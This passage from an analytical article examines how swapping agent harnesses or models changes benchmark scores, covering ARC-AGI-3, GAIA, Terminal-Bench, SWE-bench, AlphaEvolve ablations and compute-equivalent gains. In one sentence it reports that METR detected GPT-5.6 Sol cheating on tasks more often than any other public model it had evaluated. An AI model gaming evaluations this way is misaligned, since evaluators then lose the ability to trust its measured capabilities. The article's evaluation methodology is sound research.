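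The benefit of reasoning effort also depends on the harness. Going from no reasoning to maximum effort adds 27.5 points in the Standard harness and 1.9 in the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scores 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

That bottom row is also hard to reconcile with any simple account of what the adapter does. If the "none" setting really turns hidden reasoning off, the adapter has little or no reasoning to keep, yet the gain is 61.5 points. Most of that gain would then have to come from compaction or some other difference between the harnesses. Swapping harnesses alone can't settle this, but two extra sets of runs, one with only the reasoning kept and one with only compaction, would help.

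The adapter also cost less at every effort level, by a third at maximum and by 60% at medium. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, ARC Prize counted 49% fewer tokens in the adapter. So the extra points didn't come from higher spending or token use.

ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so the table doesn't show how much scores vary by chance. In the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning, which may be real or noise. The gap between the harnesses is much too wide for chance to explain, but the difference between a 36-point effect and a 39-point one means little.

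### The score of GPT-5.6 Sol

Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on the same Semi-Private tasks in the official harness in July 2026. OpenAI found this puzzling because Sol had finished Pokémon FireRed and solved open problems in mathematics. Two OpenAI staff members, Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders, examined Sol's games and found that it spent a long time on every action and made little progress. They rebuilt the harness to retain the model's reasoning and compact old history, and ran Sol on the public games.

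On those games, Sol scored 13.3% in the official harness and 38.3% in OpenAI's, a swap effect of 25 points, and used about a sixth as many output tokens in OpenAI's. OpenAI kept the context about the same size (175,000 tokens rather than 175,000 characters, which it says are nearly equivalent for game grids), so the comparison is reasonably fair on that point. But OpenAI changed both settings and gives no score for either alone.

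The two published scores for Sol that people most often compare, 7.8% and 38.3%, come from different tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the 30.2% is one of ARC Prize's own verified results and covers only high effort, because the testing window was short. Sol's 38.3% and Opus 5's 30.2% therefore differ in model, harness and tasks.

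It is unclear whether the public or the Semi-Private games are easier. ARC Prize's testing policy describes the public games as harder, while its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* describes them as easier by design. Sol's scores in the official harness (13.3% on public games, 7.8% on the others) fit the second description.

A similar mix-up followed Astra's launch, when 99.9% for Astra circulated next to 7.8% for Sol. Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own coverage made this comparison. Of the 92 points between the scores, 55 are the difference between the two models in the Standard harness, and the other 37 are the difference between Astra's best scores in the two harnesses. The gap could also be split by comparing the two models in the adapter and Sol's scores across the two harnesses, but that would require Sol's adapter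 score on the Semi-Private tasks, which none of these sources gives.

Sol also seems to have gained less than Astra from a similar change. OpenAI's harness removed 29% of Sol's shortfall on the public games, compared with more than 95% of Astra's on the Semi-Private games. If the difference isn't due to the games themselves, better memory helps most when the model can already figure out how a game works.

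### Which harness should count

ARC Prize originally held that custom harnesses did not belong on its official leaderboard. The Decoder reported at the benchmark's release that the foundation wanted to measure the AI's general intelligence, not the human intelligence that goes into a task-specific system. Tests with Duke University supported this position, as Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game in a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists the foundation's own "Human Intelligence Harness", into which its staff built as much human insight as they could, and which scored 95.3% on the public games in April 2026. In May, the foundation got 5.2% on those games with OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness, with memory and code execution switched on. The two entries may use different models, but a difference of 90 points is hard to explain without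 the knowledge that people put into the first harness.

OpenAI trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning and runs them that way in ChatGPT and Codex, so it argues that testing them in a harness that discards this reasoning measures a product nobody uses. It recommends using its own settings for evaluations. OpenAI benefits from this recommendation, though TNW notes that any developer can use the same features.

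The Decoder reports that François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, replied that he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that are available to all API users and weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3. He conceded that using different settings for different providers could make the comparison unfair, but he finds this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. The adapter qualifies under Chollet's rule. TNW also mentions an Nvidia harness that took Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. Whether it qualifies depends on whether Nvidia designed it around the games.

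There is a good argument for the adapter in ARC Prize's own testing policy, which aims to give humans and AI systems the same test. A person playing one of these games remembers what they were thinking two moves ago. A model in the July harness did not, except for what it had written in its notes. On this point, the adapter is closer to the human condition. (ARC Prize uses the same reasoning against a third harness, PRO-LONG, in which Astra could write and run code, because its human testers had no code interpreter.)

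The argument for the Standard harness is that it makes models easier to compare. Each provider's memory features are different, so ranking models in their own adapters partly ranks the providers' engineering. A common interface avoids this, but it also has different versions, and some suit one provider's models better than another's. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of OpenAI interface without features that Anthropic's interface already offered. When ARC Prize tested Opus 4.8, it changed the system prompt after noticing that GPT and Gemini models behaved differently from the others under the original one.

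ARC Prize now uses the Standard harness to compare models under one minimal interface, which it believes a future AGI should be able to cope with, and the adapter to measure how well a model performs with the tools its provider made for it. This seems right, as long as each score is labelled with its harness. Both the blog post and the testing policy promise clear labels, but ARC Prize's *Results*, an overview with entries up to 20 November 2026, has a single ARC-AGI-3 column and names no harness. It lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6, which is the Standard figure, and 99.95% for GPT-6, which can only be the adapter's.

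The published figures for Astra also vary slightly between sources. TNW found 98.6% in the draft OpenAI sent to journalists, 99.99% in the live post, and 66% for the Standard harness in a post by Chollet. The table listing 62.7% and 99.9% remains the primary record.

Later entries in the overview include 100.00% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. If those are adapter scores, they now barely distinguish the leading models, and the Standard scores would be more informative to publish.

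### Three harnesses on GAIA

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) is closer to an experiment on harnesses in general than ARC Prize's work, which wasn't designed as one. Starace published his hypotheses before collecting the data. GAIA is a benchmark of questions for a general assistant that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models in three harnesses on the 53 Level 1 questions and the 86 harder Level 2 questions, with three attempts at each question.

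The first harness is ReAct, the standard single loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The second, Planner-Actor-Rater, has one role that breaks the task into parts, another that carries them out with tools, and a third that reviews the progress and either accepts it or asks for revisions. In the third, planner-then-executor, the model writes a plan without access to tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt. The same model plays every role.

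Starace's main statistic is the gap between a model's best and worst harness. At Level 2, the gaps were as follows.

| Model | Gap, all errors counted as failures | Gap, faulty attempts left out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 points | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 points | 6 points |

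The study's headline result, a 28-point difference for Opus, depends on how one treats a technical fault. Anthropic's servers sometimes returned an error code that the client software couldn't read, and the attempt failed. This mostly affected Opus and Sonnet in the two structured harnesses. In Planner-Actor-Rater, Opus completed only 82% of its Level 2 attempts. With the faulty attempts left out, it got 84% right, against 56% in ReAct. Counting them as failures lowers the 84% to about 70%.

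Starace treats the larger gap as the corrected one. That is reasonable if the fault affected attempts at random, but it probably arose when the model was fetching web pages, and questions that need many web pages may be harder. If all the lost attempts would have failed anyway, the gap is 14 points. The true gap is likely between 14 and 28 points, above the 10-point threshold that Starace had set in advance. That threshold was for Level 1, where Haiku's gap was 23 points.

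The gap between the best and worst of three harnesses is also biased upward, because it can't be negative and even equally good harnesses would differ by luck. If each made 258 independent attempts with a true pass rate of 80%, the best and worst would differ by about 4 points on average. Starace reads the intervals for GPT-5.5's 6-point gap as narrowly excluding zero, but an interval for a quantity that is never negative nearly always excludes zero. Comparing harnesses in pairs avoids this problem. For GPT-5.5, the difference between Planner-Actor-Rater and ReAct was 1.6 points, with an interval that includes zero. For Opus, it was 14.0 points with the faulty attempts counted as failures, with an interval from 6.2 to 22.1.

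It is harder to tell what caused the gains. Starace meant to give all three harnesses the same tools, but ReAct ran with its default set, which had a full web browser and no text editor. The other two had web search and a text editor. Every comparison with ReAct therefore changes the tools as well as the loop. In Starace's regression, the two structured harnesses gave Opus nearly the same advantage over ReAct. They share both their tools and a separate planning stage, and either could account for much of that advantage.

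The two structured harnesses differ only in structure, and comparing them gives clear results for some models. At Level 2, Gemini got 86.0% right in planner-then-executor at $0.23 per correct answer, and 75.2% in Planner-Actor-Rater at $0.41. At Level 1, Haiku got only 22.6% right in planner-then-executor, about 23 points below its score in its best harness. Writing a single plan in advance may help only models that write good plans.

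Starace also tried to predict where the gains would come from, and mostly failed. He expected planner-then-executor to help most on questions with attached documents, where he thought planning the order of operations would matter. This happened in only one of ten combinations of model and level, and that result disappeared when he left out the faulty attempts. He also expected stronger models to be less sensitive to the harness. With the faulty attempts left out, the gap between harnesses at Level 1 shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, but at Level 2 it didn't shrink.

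Starace's logs show differences in behaviour that don't appear in the accuracy figures. Averaged over the five models at Level 2, an attempt took 22 tool calls and 151 seconds in ReAct, and 6.4 calls and 93 seconds in planner-then-executor. After a tool error, ReAct attempts reached the right answer 38% of the time, compared with 57% in Planner-Actor-Rater. The higher rate could come from a reviewer catching failed steps, or from tools that fail in less damaging ways.

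### Similar pass rates at very different prices

Coding harnesses can be much closer in pass rate. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source harnesses (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK) on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a benchmark of command-line tasks. For each model, pass rates in any two harnesses differed by 0 to 8 points. Only the largest difference had a 95% interval that excluded zero.

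This doesn't establish that the harnesses are equally good. By the sample-size formula for ablations, detecting a 5-point difference at a pass rate of 50% takes 1,600 attempts per harness, and pairing the tasks reduces this only somewhat. With 50 tasks, a real gap of a few points would usually go undetected.

The cost differences were not subtle. The number of tokens consumed per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Tokens per solved task means

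$$\frac{\text{tokens used on all tasks}}{\text{number of tasks solved}},$$

so the numerator includes everything a harness spends on tasks it never solves. A harness that gives up early on a hopeless task and one that keeps going until it hits a limit can have the same pass rate and very different bills.

Vats and Golev's records of how runs failed fit this. OpenCode's failures tended to involve idle loops and running out of time. OpenHands-SDK's involved failed verification and reaching the maximum number of turns, and Goose's were mainly errors of reasoning. The same patterns appeared with both models, so Vats and Golev attribute them to the harnesses. They could not have learned this from the pass rates alone, and it required no extra runs. They add that turns in which the agent takes no action also use up the developer's time, because someone has to wait for them.

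### Why the sizes differ so much

Depending on the study, changing the harness moves a score by anywhere from less than a point to 80 points. Much of this variation comes from the choice of baseline. In the Terminal-Bench Pro study, all three harnesses are complete products for the same kind of work, and none lacks anything essential. In the ARC-AGI-3 swap, the Standard harness lacks a memory feature that Astra's makers expect it to have, and memory is crucial in those games. In the BOBA comparison, a shell is enough to do the work, and richer harnesses added nothing. A large swap effect often means that one of the two harnesses lacks something the tasks require.

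The amount of tuning matters in the same way. Starace cites a comparison by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 passed 33% of SWE-bench Verified with little effort to improve its performance and 62.2% with a lot. He also notes that METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, spent two to three weeks of engineering time on harnesses for two models in its study of time horizons and less on the others. Swapping a tuned harness for an untuned one also measures the effect of the tuning, and if the harness was tuned on the test tasks, part of the gain won't carry over to other tasks.

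Budgets can be unequal even when the settings look equal, because limits on turns, tokens, money and time each favour a different harness. Suppose two coding harnesses both solve 40% of tasks, one using half a million tokens per solved task and the other twenty million. With no limit, the swap effect is zero. With a limit of one million tokens per task, the second harness would lose most of its successes, and the effect would be large. Both results are correct for their budgets. In Wang and colleagues' rescoring, a stricter time limit also widened the gap between harnesses.

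ARC Prize's policy caps each run at $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs cost more, from $17,332 to $49,791. Had ARC Prize enforced the cap, none would have finished, and the runs in the Standard harness would have stopped much further from the end. A careful report on a harness swap gives the score at one fixed budget, and preferably at several, along with the actual cost of the runs.

Some harnesses also score higher simply because more of their runs end with an answer. For tasks that require a final answer, the pass rate $v$ is a product,

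$$v = a \times q,$$

where $a$ is the share of attempts that end in an answer and $q$ is the share of those answers that are right. The two factors can move in opposite directions. Opus in Planner-Actor-Rater had $a = 0.82$ and $q = 0.84$, for a product of about 0.69. In ReAct nearly every attempt finished, but only 56% were right, so the overall difference of about 13 points combines a large gain in correctness with a loss from unfinished runs. Wang and colleagues' medical tasks went mostly the other way, and their harnesses differed far more in $a$ than in $q$.

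When $a$ is low, the fix is usually easy, such as a longer output limit, a working connection or a check that the answer file exists. Raising a low $q$ requires giving the model better information, a better plan or more ability. An attempt without an answer is still a failure for the user, so the product of $a$ and $q$ is still the right measure of a deployed system.

### Models that learned in one of the harnesses

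A company that trains a model and also builds a harness can train the model on tasks inside that harness, or at least under the same conventions. The model may then do better there than in an equally good harness with different conventions. A researcher who swapped the harnesses would attribute the whole difference to the harness, when part of it comes from the fit between the model and the harness.

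OpenAI's explanation of Sol's low score is the most direct evidence, because OpenAI states how it trains its models. In training, the models produce private reasoning that stays in the conversation history, and when the history gets too long, the system summarises it and continues. A harness that discards the reasoning therefore runs the model under conditions unlike its training. OpenAI adds that at least one earlier low public score had also turned out to come from a harness that dropped the reasoning.

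But a model without that training would probably also play better if it could remember its earlier thinking. The tripled score shows that memory matters in these games, though not how much of the gain comes from training with that kind of memory. Separating the two effects would require swapping in a harness that gives the model the same information in an unfamiliar form, for instance by renaming tools or moving instructions to a different place.

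The other evidence is mixed. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Anthropic's Claude Code than in the SEAL harness. Training could explain this, but so could Claude Code being the better harness for every model. On Wang and colleagues' hospital tasks, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B did worse in OpenAI's own Codex than in Claude Code. Clearly, a model doesn't always do best in its maker's harness, though OpenAI may not have trained that model for Codex. Starace found that Planner-Actor-Rater clearly beat ReAct at Level 2 for the Anthropic models but not for Gemini or GPT-5.5. That looks like an effect of how each company trains its models, but he turned off hidden reasoning for all of them, and the harnesses had different web tools.

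Independent evaluators have to choose a harness for every new model. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up the Codex harness for outside assessors, but METR ran Sol in its own ReAct harness, which it had also used for other public models. Using the same harness keeps the models comparable, but if Sol does better in Codex, METR's measurement understates what Sol can do for someone who uses that product. The result was also uncertain because Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model METR had evaluated in that harness, and the measured time horizon depends heavily on how METR detects and counts those attempts.

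Comparing two harnesses with only one model can't show whether a vendor's harness is better in general or only better for the vendor's own models. That requires running at least one other company's model in the same two harnesses. If both models gain equally from the vendor's harness, the harness is better. If only the vendor's model gains, the gain comes from the pairing, and a customer who plans to use the harness with a different model shouldn't expect it.

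## Running different models in the same harness

A model swap keeps the harness, the tasks, the grader and the budget fixed and puts in a weaker, older or simply different model. In the notation of the harness swap, the effect in harness $h$ is

$$E_h(m \to m') = v(m',h) - v(m,h).$$

If a weak model gets the same result as a strong one in the same harness, the strong model's extra ability wasn't needed. The result must be due to something the two runs share, which could be the harness, the way the experimenter set up the task, or a search budget so large that even a poor guesser would succeed. Swapping the model doesn't by itself show which of these was responsible.

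If the result collapses when a weak model is swapped into the harness, it depended on having a better model than the substitute. It may have depended just as much on the harness, because a result that requires both disappears when either is removed. In most swaps, the weak model keeps part of the score.

### Haiku and Opus on Terminal-Bench 2

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) automates the design of harnesses. A coding agent (Claude Code with Opus 4.6) reads the code, scores and full logs of every harness tried so far, writes a new one and tests it. The paper reports pass rates on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 hard command-line tasks, for a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a large one, Claude Opus 4.6. Four harnesses have results for both models.

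| Harness | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Effect of the model swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.5% | 58.0% | 30.5 points |
| Terminus 2 | 28.3% | 62.9% | 34.6 points |
| Terminus-KIRA | 33.7% | 74.7% | 41.0 points |
| Meta-Harness | 37.6% | 76.4% | 38.8 points |

Haiku passes 29.8% of tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 37.6% in Meta-Harness, a gain of 7.8 points. Replacing Haiku with Opus in Meta-Harness adds another 38.8 points, about five times as much. The model matters more here, but the ratio depends on which harness is the baseline. Haiku passes only 13.9% in OpenHands, so moving it from OpenHands to Meta-Harness adds 23.7 points.

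The interaction between model and harness is small here. Changing the model accounts for 72% of the 48.1-point gap between Haiku in Terminus 2 and Opus in Meta-Harness if the model changes before the harness, and 81% if it changes after.

The 7.8 points are probably an overestimate for new tasks, because Lee and colleagues searched for harnesses and scored them on the same 89 tasks. They defend this as common practice on a small, expensive benchmark, and they checked the harness code for leaked task details. The search's main addition to Terminus-KIRA is modest. Before the model's first turn, the harness runs a command that lists the working folder, the installed programming languages and the package managers, which saves the model two to four turns of exploring. The new harness did better than Terminus-KIRA on 7 of the 89 tasks.

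(Lee and colleagues use "Meta-Harness" for both the search and the best harness it finds. If the two scores come from different versions, the bottom row of the table changes the harness along with the model. The Terminus-KIRA row doesn't have this problem and shows a similar effect.)

### Successive Claude models in SWE-agent

Guo and colleagues collected published scores on SWE-bench Verified, including those of a series of Claude models that ran in SWE-agent, an open-source coding harness, with added tools. Several of these models also ran in mini-SWE-agent.

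| Model | SWE-agent with tools | mini-SWE-agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.0% | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.2% | 52.8% | 10.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.4% | 64.9% | 7.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4 | 73.2% | 67.6% | 5.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | | 76.8% | |

In SWE-agent with tools, switching to newer models raised the pass rate by 24 points over about seven months of releases. The advantage of the larger harness shrank with each newer model, probably because stronger models need less help from the harness. For example, a stronger model can write its own search command where a weaker one needs a ready-made search tool.

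On Terminal-Bench 2, the harness also made less difference for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-5. The newer model added 18.8 points in Terminus 2 (35.2% to 54.0%) and 13.3 in Codex (49.6% to 62.9%), so Codex's lead over the simpler harness fell from 14.4 points to 8.9. But Opus gains more than the weaker Haiku when Meta-Harness replaces Terminus 2 (13.5 points compared with 9.3).

Guo and colleagues warn that these scores don't come from a controlled experiment. Reasoning settings and retry budgets differ between entries, and Opus 4.5 scores 74.4% instead of 76.8% when it reasons at medium effort. Newer models may also have seen more of the benchmark's public issues in training, which would look like an improvement in the model. The 24-point rise is too large for settings to explain, but the gap between the harnesses shrinks by only a few points per step, which could be partly an artefact.

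### AlphaEvolve with only a small model

AlphaEvolve is Google's system for discovering algorithms and mathematical constructions. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each new version, and the system builds on the good ones (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). Its best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. The previous record of 49 had stood for 56 years.

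The ablations in *AlphaEvolve* use two problems. One is the search for faster matrix multiplication. The other is the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. Novikov and colleagues changed one thing at a time:

- *No evolution.* The language model always starts from the same initial program, so no proposal can build on an earlier one.
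- *No context.* The prompt leaves out information about the specific problem.
- *No meta prompts.* The system no longer uses a language model to improve its own prompts.
- *No full-file evolution.* The model may change only the loss function, the part of the program that measures how far a candidate is from a solution. In the full system, the winning matrix program also had a new optimiser, new starting values and new settings, which took 15 successive changes.
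- *Small model only.* One small model makes all the proposals, instead of a mixture of small and large ones.

They ran all five on matrix multiplication and only the first two on kissing numbers, with three runs for each setting. Every removal gave worse final results than the full system, and they call each component's contribution significant. They plot the score against the share of the computing budget used, averaged over many targets, but give no effect sizes in the text.

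The small-model experiment swaps the model and shows that the larger models helped. Its results are averaged over targets, so they don't show whether the small model would have found the 48-multiplication algorithm, which is the result people quote. The swap also removes both the quality of the large model and the variety from mixing models, so it can't separate their effects.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and found that runs with only top models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used cheaper ones. They suggest that weaker models add variety, even when their ideas are worse on average.

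They also compared a cheap and an expensive model on an inequality about how much a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself. In 50 runs with the cheap model and 20 with the expensive one, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls. It cost about 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token, so at equal call lengths it reached the same point for between a seventh and a fifteenth of the price. Beating the published bound cost a few dollars. On a harder problem in finite geometry, the construction of Nikodym sets, the cheap model never reached the most elaborate constructions. The harness and a larger search budget were therefore enough to make up for the weaker model on the inequality, but not on the Nikodym sets.

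Whether a better model helps also depends on what the harness lets it do. AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, used small models and gained nothing from larger ones. It needed millions of proposals, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands. FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines, and its prompts contained little beyond earlier solutions, so a stronger model probably had no way to use its extra knowledge.

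### Taking the language model out

In the extreme version of the swap, the experimenter replaces the language model with a simple procedure that proposes either random changes or changes from a list that a programmer wrote in advance. The evaluator, the starting program and the rule for keeping good candidates stay the same, and both versions get the same number of evaluations. If random proposals reach the same result, the evaluator and the selection rule were responsible for it, and it provides very little evidence about AI.

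The number of evaluations matters because enough guesses will find almost anything. If each proposal independently reaches the target with probability $q$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ proposals is

$$P = 1 - (1-q)^n,$$

and a 95% chance takes about $3/q$ proposals. Suppose a language model succeeds once in a thousand proposals and random changes succeed once in a million (invented numbers). After 3,000 evaluations, the language model has a 95% chance of success and the random procedure 0.3%. But if an evaluation takes a millisecond, the random procedure can do the 3 million it needs in 50 minutes on one processor, perhaps for less than 3,000 calls to the language model would cost. Equal evaluations test whether the model makes better proposals. Equal cost tests whether anyone should pay for them.

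Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge this problem, writing that brute force is hard to beat when scoring a candidate takes little compute, since a call to a language model takes far more compute than a small random change. To address this, they had the model write search programs instead of candidates. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and tries millions of candidates on its own.

This makes AlphaEvolve much more effective, but it makes "the same number of evaluations" ambiguous. A thousand proposals at 100 seconds each use about 28 hours of processor time, and a fair control would give a standard hand-written search method the same 28 hours. None of the five AlphaEvolve ablations does this. Novikov and colleagues argue that hand-written rules for changing programs are hard to design and miss important features of a problem, which is plausible but isn't a measurement. Georgiev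 and colleagues concede that experts with traditional methods could probably have matched some of their improvements. They see AlphaEvolve's advantage as scale, because a new problem takes at most a few hours to set up.

*Meta-Harness* includes a milder control, best-of-N, which keeps the model but removes the search. On a text classification task, Opus 4.6 proposed each harness independently from the same starting point. The search methods used the same model and the same number of evaluations.

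| Method | Best accuracy | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | 56.7% | 50.0% |
| TTT-Discover | 45.6% | 34.1% |
| Best-of-N | 44.2% | 34.0% |
| OpenEvolve | 43.3% | 39.1% |

The best harness found by OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, was no better than the best of a set of independent guesses (best-of-N), although OpenEvolve's typical proposal was better. Anyone who reported only OpenEvolve's 43.3% might have credited the evolutionary search for a result Opus could reach without it. Meta-Harness beat best-of-N by 12.5 points, so its search did contribute. When Lee and colleagues gave the proposing agent only code and scores, without the logs of earlier runs, the best accuracy fell to 41.3%.

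An experimenter can also randomise one component of the harness. On olympiad mathematics, Lee and colleagues tested a harness that finds similar solved problems and adds them to the prompt, and compared these with randomly chosen examples. For the open model GPT-OSS-20B, the selected examples added 3.0 points, while random ones lowered the score by 5.8. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the selected examples added 6.3 points and random ones 2.4, so more than a third of that gain came from having examples of any kind.

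Sometimes the structure around the model is unnecessary. *The Little Scientist* (2026) describes an agent that must state a hypothesis and predict the outcome before each change to a program, then fill in a worksheet comparing the prediction with the result. In an ablation, a minimal loop around a language model performed as well as the full agent.

### When a small model matches a large one

*CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, used the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B to beat AlphaEvolve's published result for packing 32 circles into a square, but only with the full version of its harness. For 26 circles, a naive baseline matched the full version but needed more than twice as many evaluations, which suggests that more evaluations could replace much of the harness on that problem.

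The comparison doesn't show that a small open model can do what Google's models did, because the harness changed along with the model. The small model also started from a better position. Novikov and colleagues tried more than 50 mathematical problems, most of them suggested by outside mathematicians, and improved on the best known construction in about 20% of them. Someone who retries one of the successful problems already knows that the record can be beaten, by roughly how much, and how to phrase the problem so that a program can score it.

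Swapping models is misleading if the weaker model is given the part of the problem that was hard to find. In an example with invented numbers, a model finds a security flaw in a project of 10,000 files. A critic gives a small model only the one flawed file, and the small model spots the flaw 90% of the time. If it also flags 5% of harmless files, it would raise about 500 false alarms across the whole project. A fair comparison starts both models from the same place and counts false alarms.

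The harness can also contain the stronger model's work. Opus 4.6 wrote the harness in which Haiku scored 37.6%, so part of Haiku's score is due to Opus, just as the skills that Opus wrote helped Gemini in Harness². Swapping the model that attempts the tasks doesn't remove the contribution of the model that designed the harness.

Swapping models can also make a weak model look worse than it is if the harness was tuned for a stronger one. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) is a harness for models of one to nine billion parameters that run on a home computer. It runs its own checks on the working folder and does not accept the work as done if they fail, which is the kind of stopping rule that should help such models most.

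Google's Gemma 4 E2B, which has about two billion parameters, scored 0.821 out of 1 in the Mingbird harness and 0.271 in the best of three other open harnesses. Across those three, 31 of its 54 runs scored zero, and 53 stopped within the first two minutes, though they had at least ninety. A researcher who had swapped this model into one of those three harnesses would have seen a large drop in score and might have concluded that the model couldn't do the tasks.

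Wang and Huang wrote both the harness and the tasks, which favours Mingbird. Their ablation is stronger evidence because it used 18 tasks not used in the design. Switching off five of the six completion checks lowered the score by 0.152 (95% interval 0.064 to 0.246). Putting the same instruction in the task text instead did not close the gap.

The remedy is to tune a harness for each model with the same effort and compare the best results:

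$$\max_h v(m',h) - \max_h v(m,h).$$

This takes a lot of compute, because it needs a separate search for each model. A check that takes less is to see whether a tuned harness still helps when the model changes. Lee and colleagues chose their mathematics harness using GPT-OSS-20B and then ran it with four other models. All five models gained between 1.6 and 8.7 points, and GPT-OSS-20B gained only 3.0, so that harness, at least, wasn't tailored to one model.

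### Scores near zero and near 100%

Long tasks exaggerate the difference between models. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a mistake at any step makes the attempt fail. A model that gets each step right with probability $s$ passes with probability $s^{20}$.

| Success per step | 90% | 95% | 98% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 12% | 36% | 67% | 82% |

On this simple assumption, the pass rates of 37.6% for Haiku and 76.4% for Opus correspond to per-step success rates of 95.2% and 98.7%. Replacing Opus with Haiku halved the pass rate, but Haiku may still do nearly every step correctly, and a harness that caught a few of its mistakes could recover much of the loss. Real agents can often correct a mistake, so the actual per-step rates will differ.

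A weak model that passes no tasks could be close to passing or nowhere near it. Partial scores or easier versions of the tasks can separate these cases. When scores are near the maximum, two models can look equal because the tasks no longer distinguish them, as with Astra's different effort levels in ARC Prize's adapter.

### Harness gains in units of training compute

Harness gains are hard to compare across tasks because a point on one benchmark isn't equivalent to a point on another. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*, which is the factor by which the computing power ("compute") used to train the model would have had to increase to give the same improvement.

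The calculation has four steps. Take a model trained with compute $C$ and measure its score. Add the improvement, such as a tool or an agent loop, and measure the score again. Then estimate the compute $C'$ at which a model without the improvement would reach that higher score. The gain is $C'/C$. If $p_0$ is the score without the improvement and $p_1$ the score with it, both as functions of training compute, $C'$ solves

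$$p_0(C') = p_1(C).$$

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so they usually used published results to calculate a lower bound on the gain. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model with access to a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on several benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much training compute as Toolformer, so on those benchmarks the tools are worth more than a 20-fold increase in training compute.

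| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | more than 20 | unchanged |
| Step-by-step reasoning prompts | more than 9 | 10 times |
| LATS, an agent harness, on coding problems | more than 10 | about 80 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers in mathematics | more than 26 | 200 times |

LATS is the only agent harness with an estimated gain, because the data for two other scaffolds were insufficient. That gain is much less impressive when the running cost of LATS is taken into account. The figures exclude the human labour of building each improvement.

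The measure assumes that $C$ is the least compute that reaches the original score and that the models belong to one family with a known relation between compute and score. That relation matters a great deal. If the score rises by $\beta$ points for every tenfold increase in compute, an improvement of $\Delta$ points has a compute-equivalent gain of

$$10^{\Delta/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 10$, a 10-point improvement is equivalent to 10 times the compute, and with $\beta = 5$, it is equivalent to 100 times. The gain can be very large on benchmarks where scaling helps little, and Davidson and colleagues' largest estimates are above 2,000 for mathematics and 3,900 for following instructions. They caution that a gain of 5 on one benchmark doesn't make an improvement as useful as 5 times the training compute, which tends to help everywhere. They also note that the gain can change with model size,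 since step-by-step prompting usually helps larger models more.

Later researchers have applied the idea mainly to training methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) replaces the single factor with a function $f(C)$, so that a new training method with compute $C/f(C)$ matches the old one with compute $C$. An algorithm whose advantage grows with scale will seem to improve year after year, just because people train larger models with it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures progress both as the fall in compute needed for a fixed capability and as the rise in capability for a fixed amount of compute, but its data are too limited to show how either depends on scale.

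We can't apply any of this to Haiku and Opus on Terminal-Bench 2, because Anthropic hasn't published their training compute. A rougher approach is to compare a harness change with a model generation. On SWE-bench Verified, switching Claude 3.7 Sonnet from mini-SWE-agent to SWE-agent with tools added 10.4 points, while keeping mini-SWE-agent and upgrading to Sonnet 4 added 12.1. For that model, the better harness raised the score almost as much as upgrading one generation.

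*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) applies a similar calculation to METR's time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Let $Y$ be the horizon, $C$ the training compute, and $\varepsilon$ the percentage by which the horizon grows when compute grows by 1%. Progress from everything other than compute, $A$, is then

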